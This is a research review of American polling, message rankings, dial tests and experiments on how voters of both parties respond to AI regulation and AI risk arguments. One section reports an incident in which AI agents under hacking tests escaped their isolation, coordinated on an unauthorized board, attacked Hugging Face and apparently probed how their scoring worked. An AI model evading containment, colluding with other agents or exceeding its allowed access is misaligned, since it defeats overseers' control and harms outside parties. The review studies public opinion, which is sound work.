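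*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which argues in the report that most voters want binding rules. *Trump and AI* (2026) presents another online survey of 1,007 likely voters but does not identify a sponsor. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) covers a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults.

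| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| Politico, Sept. 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
| Politico, Sept. 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
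| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | Worried about losing job or hours to AI (employed people) | 50% | 32% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |

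Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every question, but around half of Republicans or more usually give the worried answer too. The table has two exceptions. Only about a third of employed Republicans worried about their own job or hours, and Republicans were almost evenly split on pausing AI development, with 44% in favor and 40% wanting it to continue.

Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its full sample, but only about 339 of its respondents were Republicans. The margin for a difference between the parties is therefore about 10 points, so the 11-point gap on export controls is only slightly larger than that margin, and the 5-point gap on the off switch is within it.

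The pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, whereas Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, which excludes nonvoters. In the Politico poll, 22% of all respondents were unsure about a pause, compared with 16% of the right and 13% of the left, so the people in neither group must have been much less sure. They may be the easiest to persuade, but a comparison of the two parties leaves them out.

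The parties have changed places on concern about AI. According to Anderson and Bishop, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the same share among Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. The 9-point gap in the AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that Democrats have since become the more concerned party, but that survey used different wording and a different kind of sample, which may explain part of the change.

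### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation and by 21% when it was mandatory safety standards, so advocates and opponents of a ban could both quote the survey accurately. Support for banning local data centers similarly fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included safeguards.

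Wording can also create or hide a party gap. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The gap was 14 points on the Politico question about a pause, even though the two policies would be similar in practice if no company could demonstrate control.

One reason is probably the format, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, while Politico's poll let them choose continued development. Another may be the date. By the time of the Politico poll, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Donald Trump had rejected the idea. Republicans who were asked about a pause in that September poll may have been reacting to who supported it.

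In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. Support for national-security testing of the most capable models was lower in both parties, at 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The 9-point gap may therefore mean that the national-security frame mainly reduces Democratic support, rather than that it increases Republican support. The questions differed in other details, so this isn't a clean test of the frame.

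### What the parties share

Republicans and Democrats agree most strongly on keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to do this, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and Republicans agreed on both. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

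The parties largely agree that the government should protect workers, but Democrats worry more about their own jobs. Half of employed Democrats in the Annenberg survey worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, compared with a third of Republicans. A message about protecting American workers could therefore appeal to both parties, while one that tells readers their own job is at risk would match a worry more common among Democrats.

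Protecting children also has support in both parties, though the evidence comes mostly from legislation. The Take It Down Act, which aims to stop the spread of sexual deepfakes and other intimate images published without consent, passed Congress with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump. But few people want to defend such images, so the vote doesn't show that parents in both parties would support limits on chatbots or on the development of more powerful AI.

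Democrats and Republicans also mostly agree that states should be able to regulate AI. Only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from doing so.

### What divides them

In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that minimizing AI's environmental harm is highly important. Republicans were more likely to give high importance to growing the economy and competing with countries such as China. Appeals to the environment therefore start with an advantage among Democrats, as appeals to the race with China do among Republicans.

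When pollsters spell out the choice, most voters reject the popular argument that the United States shouldn't slow AI down because it is racing China. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Most Republicans chose caution, though they were more likely than Democrats to want speed. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, though Republicans were again more resistant.

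Support for working with other countries is far lower in both parties than support for testing or an off switch. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported coordinating with allies on AI standards. A message that asks for a treaty therefore has to persuade more people in either party than one that asks for testing.

Which party has more trust in AI regulators depends on who is in power. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats again trusted the US government less than Republicans did in February 2026. As its title indicates,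 this was a change on that question. CBS News reported a poll in which most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

Democrats want more regulation of AI but distrust the government that would impose it, while Republicans trust the government more but are less eager for new rules. If the gap in trust mostly reflects Trump's presidency, it could reverse under a Democratic president, and advocates would have to rewrite any message based on it.

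### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls disagree about which party voters favor on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. On September 29, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. That 13-point lead is about the same as their 12-point lead in voting intentions for the House, so it may have little to do with AI.

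In an April Fox News (2026) poll, 51% favored Democrats on AI and 46% favored Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Almost everyone in that poll named a party. When AP-NORC gave people other options, about 4 in 10 said they trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half said their own party was better on the issue.

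In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure about it. While 73% put safety ahead of innovation, only 28% thought Trump did. Many Republicans have not yet taken their view of AI policy from the president, so a message could reach them before they do.

### Do people divide over rules or over companies?

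An experiment supports the idea that AI regulation is not yet a left-right issue. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random.

Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the aim, authorship and scope varied independently of who was answering, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

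People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The other two features, who has authority and whether rules are national or international, mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology didn't shape preferences on any of the three features, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favor government authority more than people on the right did. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

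The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, seems to point the other way. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year (44% versus 35%).

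These results are compatible, because one concerns rules and the other concerns companies. The conjoint proposals mentioned no politician, party or company, whereas OpenAI has become associated with an administration that supports the industry. Anthropic angered the same administration by refusing to lift limits on military and surveillance uses of its technology, and the gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. This compares only two companies, but it suggests that people develop partisan feelings about the people and brands involved before they develop them about the policy.

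The conjoint study is weaker evidence about American parties than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about economic matters such as income equality and public ownership, and pooled the answers from countries as different as China and Brazil. An American Republican who cares about religion and immigration might not count as right-wing on that scale. The proposals also left out the environment and competition with China, which do divide Americans. The safest conclusion is that economic ideology doesn't predict much about people's views on AI rules when nobody mentions politics. Real messages rarely avoid politics, since readers can usually see who wrote them and whom they blame.

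### Arguments politicians already make

Some conservative politicians have been arguing for AI regulation for a while. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a 2025 fight over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Republicans had put in Trump's budget bill. Senator Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the ban, as did Sanders, Senator Ed Markey and union leaders. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

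Opponents on the right gave several reasons. Greene called it a violation of state rights, and Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Bannon attacked the idea of leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade.

Others on the right make a religious argument. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to create something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that evangelical concern comes from the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. This argument is close to the sanctity foundation. But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the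 White House said they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly rather than slow down, so a religious argument doesn't necessarily lead to support for a pause.

Paxton's argument is about care, which Reinero and colleagues found to be the top value of most conservatives as well as most liberals, although it is usually associated with liberals. An advocate who borrowed only the religious language would miss an argument that conservative politicians already use.

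On the left, Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence, which goes further than most Republican proposals. Another progressive argument is about corporate power. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the industry, told Woolf that the United States has protected companies from taxes and regulation since Ronald Reagan. He also dismisses the idea that today's technology poses an existential risk, except through mass unemployment and revolution. A progressive audience may therefore accept the case for regulation but reject the extinction argument.

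The 99–1 vote shows that the two camps can support the same position for different reasons, but not that any of those reasons persuaded anyone. A late compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted a senator's office in outrage, which is political pressure more than moral argument.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections provide the first evidence of how opinions about AI figure in a national vote, though mainly opinions about data centers. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most people who opposed them voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed them too, but still mostly voted for Republicans.

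NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a larger claim from the advocacy group Climate Power, that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research ran the exit poll for the group, which has an interest in showing that the issue wins votes.

Neither poll shows that data centers changed the result. Many opponents were probably already Democrats, and CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic gains mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump. People may also oppose a data center because of electricity bills, noise or land use, so their opposition is weak evidence that they worry about losing control of AI. Advocates can probably learn the most from the Republicans who opposed data centers but still voted for their party, because they show that people can agree with a position without voting on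 it.

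## Rankings, ratings and focus groups on AI risk messages

Polls show how many Republicans and Democrats want limits on AI, but not which argument would get either group to sign a petition. Since 2025, several organizations have asked people to react to the arguments themselves. Some had respondents choose between messages, others had them rate one argument at a time, and a consulting firm recorded focus groups' second-by-second reactions. None of these studies had a control group that saw no message, so they can show which messages people prefer, and sometimes whether conservatives and progressives prefer different ones, but not that a message changed anyone's mind.

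### Choosing the best and worst message

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is a way to rank a long list of messages without asking anyone to put the whole list in order. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, they prefer A to the other three, and both B and C to D. Those two choices reveal five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

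The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. If people see a message 1,000 times, pick it as best 400 times and pick it as worst 150 times, it scores +0.25. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find ones that would mobilize the public (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 MaxDiff questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least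 likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

The message about jobs ranked first, followed by the one about children and then the one about weapons of mass destruction, which had a modest score. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score.

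People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages on children and jobs, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to the messages on inequality. The messages on weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Of the themes tested, the weapons theme comes closest to an existential risk message rewritten for conservatives, since it also concerns mass death but involves a human enemy. Its appeal to Trump voters is consistent with the polls in which Republicans supported export controls and national-security testing more than Democrats did. However, a message about terrorists with AI-designed weapons is a reason to keep the technology from people who would misuse it, not to slow it down. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the theme's score that week.

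Their summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff measures how messages compare with each other, so it doesn't show how well any of them works. Suppose a jobs message raises support for a law by 6 percentage points and an extinction message raises it by 5. Most people might rank the jobs message higher, and an advocate who saw only the ranking might drop the extinction message, even though it works almost as well.

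The method can also detect small differences between messages' scores. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so if respondents' repeated answers were independent, the margin of error on a message's score would be about ±0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1.

Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology research, asked people how much 16 AI problems worried them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most, and the rest scored close together. Clearer Thinking reports that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers, so someone who worries about one problem usually worries about the others too. A respondent who picks job loss over extinction as the bigger worry may therefore be quite worried about both.

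Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero and ranked in the middle. Better-written messages might also have helped the extinction theme, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

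Finally, the respondents were predicting their own behavior, and there is reason to doubt their predictions about jobs. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of voters for the Institute for Family Studies, in which 47% were not worried at all that AI would take their job in the next two years and 27% were fairly or very worried. A jobs message can still rank first if people worry about other workers or about their children.

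### Do the parties find different arguments convincing?

Ratings have the opposite weakness to rankings, because respondents can agree with everything. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an example, and also the most detailed comparison of how the two parties judge arguments about AI regulation. The program, part of the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025.

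In a public consultation survey, respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before giving an opinion. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate checked that the arguments were the strongest available. The survey took place shortly after the White House published a plan recommending against regulating AI.

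The table covers the first proposal, which would require AI systems to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions about things like loans, hiring or medical coverage. It shows the percentage of each group that found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **For testing** | | | |
| The government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83 | 86 | 74 |
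| Companies chase profit and cut corners on safety | 86 | 84 | 79 |
| An AI system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 86 | 84 | 78 |
| Health insurers used AI to reject as many claims as possible | 85 | 83 | 72 |
| AI treats some groups worse than others | 77 | 79 | 69 |
| **Against testing** | | | |
| The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 65 | 57 | 53 |
| Industry can test its products faster than the government | 69 | 60 | 58 |
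| Companies are already liable for the harm they cause | 66 | 60 | 58 |
| Companies that harm their customers will lose them | 66 | 54 | 54 |
| Bureaucrats would put their own bias into the tests | 73 | 69 | 59 |

Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same ratings to the arguments for testing, with an average of 83% in both parties and no gap larger than 3 points. The argument about bias against minorities, older people and women, which sounds the most progressive of the five, got the lowest ratings from both parties.

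The arguments against testing convinced 68% of Republicans on average and 60% of Democrats. Republicans seem to accept the case for regulation as readily as Democrats do, but also to accept more of the case against it. If so, an advocate who wants to win over Republicans would gain little from rewriting the case for testing in conservative language, and more from answering the objections. The strongest objection in both parties was that officials would impose their own politics, so it would make sense to answer that one first.

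The argument that AI companies are reckless in their pursuit of profit was convincing to 86% of Republicans. This is surprising because liberals in the workshop experiment expected the phrase "greedy corporations" to antagonize conservatives, and many advocates would probably agree. The argument also said that caution would strengthen confidence in American AI products, which might appeal to conservatives. Conservatives who like business may also make an exception for technology companies.

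The arguments differ more in the share of people who found them "very" convincing. Accounts of harm that had already happened did best in both parties. The false accusations of fraud were very convincing to 48% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, and the insurance claims to 48% of each. The general argument that government has a duty to prevent harm was very convincing to 41% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats.

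All these ratings probably overstate how much the arguments changed people's minds. Nationally, 83% found the first argument for testing convincing and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. Respondents were probably judging whether each argument sounded reasonable.

At the end of the survey, 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents supported the testing proposal. The researchers didn't ask people's opinions before the briefing, so nobody can tell how much the arguments contributed. The sample also came from panels of people who had signed up to take online surveys, and only 7.9% of those invited responded.

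Independents found the arguments on both sides less convincing than partisans did. They were also more likely to say they had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats), so an argument that refers to the news will mean less to them.

The survey bears only indirectly on existential risk. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear AI systems could escape human control, but it grouped this with concerns that are "long term or hypothetical", and no argument relied on it. The closest proposal was a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision, with inspections by a United Nations agency. After reading the arguments, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work toward it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only about half of each party supported coordinating with allies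 on AI standards. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but an international agreement seems easier to support when it bans a specific thing people fear.

### Quotations without names

Toscano and Stone tested arguments that public figures had made about AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 voters, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

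| Speaker | Claim | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser and investor | The country must clear away red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
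| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has made, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Among voters, 18% disagreed with Altman's statement, 21% with Sacks's and 31% with Andreessen's. Voters were evenly divided only on Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral duty. Net agreement was highest for the Pope's and Hawley's statements.

The speakers argue for different positions, so this isn't a test of moral reframing. The Pope asked for AI systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", a request that hardly anyone would oppose and that commits nobody to a law. Hawley's accusation is much harsher, so his 44% may be the more impressive result.

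Comparing Altman with Andreessen is more useful. Both are enthusiastic about AI, but Andreessen made his enthusiasm a moral claim, and more people rejected his statement. Moral language apparently doesn't help when the audience doesn't already see the issue as moral, or when it suspects the speaker's motives. The respondents didn't know who was speaking, but they could probably guess that Andreessen's praise came from the industry.

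Toscano and Stone removed the names so that people would judge the words. Outside a survey, the name comes with the words and may matter more. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* reports that 56% of Americans view the Pope favorably and 27% unfavorably. Among Catholics, he is more popular with Democrats (79%) than with Republicans (67%). His name would probably help with most audiences, though somewhat less with conservatives. Hawley's name could easily reduce Democrats' support for his statement. The published figures on agreement are for voters as a whole, so they don't show whether Democrats rated his words more favorably than they would have rated him.

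### Candidates who take a position on AI

In the same survey, Toscano and Stone asked respondents whether a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Each respondent considered one candidate, randomly assigned to be a Democrat or a Republican and to hold one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI (preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers.

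Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted liability for harm to children. Harris voters were strongly against candidates who supported preemption or faster permits. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral on both, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best were strongly against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in the states where he did worst favored such candidates.

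Random assignment makes this the strongest design in the survey, but respondents were guessing how they would vote, and Toscano and Stone advise caution about their answers. Every candidate had a position on AI, so the design can show which positions do better than others but not how much a candidate gains by talking about AI at all.

The finding on red states is less certain. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in their selected states differed from Republicans elsewhere. The three positions, two candidate parties, two groups of voters and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with about 170 respondents each on average. The red states probably had more and the blue states fewer, because five of the six selected states are red. The Institute for Family Studies had also campaigned against preemption before the survey, though it tried to write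 neutral questions, and several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

For anyone concerned with existential risk, the most interesting answers were to a plainer question. Toscano and Stone asked in which situations AI companies should face major fines or penalties:

- 70% said yes if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide
- 70% said yes if it gave instructions to a terrorist
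- 69% said yes if it went rogue and shut down a power plant
- 58% said yes if it caused a major error in a legal case
- 43% said yes if it gave a student incorrect help with studying

Voters in the six selected states were mostly a little more supportive than the national average, especially in the teenager, terrorist and power plant cases. They took a system out of control as seriously as a threat to a child. This is compatible with the MaxDiff result, because people can want to punish a company for something they don't expect to happen. But it suggests that extinction messages may be weak because of what they describe, since people can picture losing control of a rogue system in a power plant.

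### Dial tests

In a dial test, participants listen to a speech or watch a video and move a dial or slider up or down as they become more or less convinced. Researchers average the readings for each group and plot them against the script. If the line for conservative men drops at a particular sentence while the line for liberal women rises, the writers know which sentence to change. Ordinary surveys collect only one answer at the end, so they lose this detail.

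*UK Compass*, a report on British voters, describes a dial test of five policy messages on AI. The strongest named who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done. The profit argument in the Maryland survey has most of these elements, which may be one reason it did so well.

A dial reading measures approval of a sentence in the context of what came before it. It doesn't show whether the person will hold the same opinion the next day. Participants usually discuss the material as a group afterwards, and a confident speaker can shift what the others are willing to say.

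Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial-test groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The research firm held the first round on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20. Its summary doesn't list the number of participants or the funder.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may distrust these men, or they may see a company's warnings about its own product as a way to advertise how powerful the product is. Hurst and Stern found that a conservative message needed a conservative source, and the executives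 may have failed to persuade conservatives for a similar reason.

The conservatives' doubts didn't make them oppose regulation. The first round also covered six policies:

- tests by the Department of Energy for dangerous capabilities
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a switch to turn AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
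- more say for citizens over data centers

Participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between the two rounds, more details emerged about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its account on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

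Engagious replaced the executives in its script with a simple account of the incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that participants had dismissed as fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

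The new script started with current problems such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and the loss of privacy. It then told the Hugging Face story and moved on to future problems, including people who use AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI that becomes a threat by itself. It ended with the six policies. Engagious reports that the script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

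The improvement may not be entirely due to the Hugging Face story, since Engagious also made other changes. It acknowledged in the second script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better.

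The samples were probably small too. If each group had ten people, a typical size, each round would include 20 conservatives. A comparison between rounds would then have a margin of error of about 0.62 standard deviations, so only a very large change could be distinguished from chance.

Still, the main finding is believable because it agrees with better-documented results. In the Maryland survey, both parties found arguments about harm that had already happened most convincing. The large chatbot study in Science linked persuasiveness to the number of factual claims. The Hugging Face story also gave people new information, so it was more like the video explaining how a carbon tax would pay people back than an appeal to purity or patriotism. The conservatives in the first round seem to have doubted the facts, and arguments from conservative values would not have answered those doubts.

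An opponent could quickly point out that the agents were being tested on their hacking skills, so some listeners may feel that they did more or less what they were built to do. METR also concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is less sinister than an escape. Advocates should probably mention both points at the start, since conservatives who learned them from the other side would have good reason to distrust the rest. The focus groups met before METR published its report, so their reactions don't show how people would respond to the fuller version.

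Other differences between liberals and conservatives remained in the second round. Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly, and they much preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips. Some conservative men objected that domestic rules wouldn't bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, even though the race with China is normally used as an argument against restraint.

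Engagious also tested a script in favor of AI, which claimed it would bring longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and participants found it weak. This offers advocates of safety limited reassurance, because Engagious doesn't say who wrote the script. If the same team wrote the script for safety, this one may not be the best case the industry could make. In the Maryland survey, where experts on both sides had checked the arguments, most respondents found each argument against testing convincing.

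### Does the 2025 verdict on existential risk hold?

From the MaxDiff results, Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They offered three explanations:

- People avoid thinking about their own death, and reminders of it make them defensive.
- People underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up.
- People engage most easily with things that relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

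They acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence for applying these ideas to AI.

If the explanation about experience is right, a real incident should help. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because many people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Hugging Face attack caused far less damage, but it gives people a real case of AI agents doing what their developers had tried to prevent. The explanation also implies that the 2025 result was partly a matter of timing.

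The explanation about death fits less well with survey results from a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk on existential risk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

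The attendees had chosen to hear a talk on the subject, and half already put the risk at 50% or more, so they weren't typical. There was no control group, and people may want to agree with a speaker they have just heard. But if reminders of death reliably made people defensive, the estimates should not have risen. A speaker at an event also has time to make the case, whereas a respondent in the MaxDiff test had one sentence to judge next to a sentence about losing their job.

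The ranking may well still hold. A campaign with room for only one sentence would probably do better with a message about jobs or children, and Engagious put both ahead of catastrophic risk in its script. But the broader claim that the public can't engage with catastrophic risk now looks too strong. In Politico's September 2026 poll, clear majorities on both the right and the left saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Repeating the MaxDiff test with messages about a real incident would show how much the ranking has changed.

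Whether advocates need the extinction argument depends on what they are asking for. Participants in Engagious's first round supported testing, incident reports and an off switch without that argument. A pause in AI development would require much greater sacrifices, and worries about jobs or children seem a weaker reason to accept them, so arguing for a pause without mentioning catastrophe may be hard.

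Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will eventually lead to protection against larger ones. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that such a campaign could win only smaller measures, such as age restrictions. A minimum age for chatbots might satisfy many parents, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

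## Randomized experiments on AI messages

Unlike the rankings and focus groups, several survey experiments on AI messages include a control group. But no published experiment appears to test AI risk messages based on different moral foundations on both conservatives and progressives. The closest ones either vary something else, such as whether the news about AI is good or bad, or use moral frames to argue in favor of AI. Most don't report results by party.

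### Moral arguments for AI in health care

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) ran the closest test, an attempt to make conservatives more favorable to AI. They first asked 400 people how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose diseases or drive cars. Social conservatives were somewhat less comfortable, apparently because they saw more risk, although ideology explained at most 4% of the variation in the answers. In a later survey, conservatives also saw more risk than liberals did in driverless cars, but not in music recommendations.

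In the first reframing experiment, Castelo and Ward gave 400 Americans a 200-word article in favor of using AI in health care. One version argued from purity, saying that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The other argued from fairness, saying that AI would give people more equal access to good care. Conservatives' support averaged 6.76 after the purity article and 6.51 after the fairness article, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liberals were less supportive after the purity article (7.07) than after the fairness article (7.90), a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. The experiment had no control group, so it is unclear whether the purity article lowered liberals' support or the fairness article raised it.

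The null result among conservatives is very weak evidence against reframing because it comes from only 54 people. The margin of error is about ±0.53 standard deviations, so the data are consistent with the purity article being far more persuasive than the fairness article, or somewhat less persuasive.

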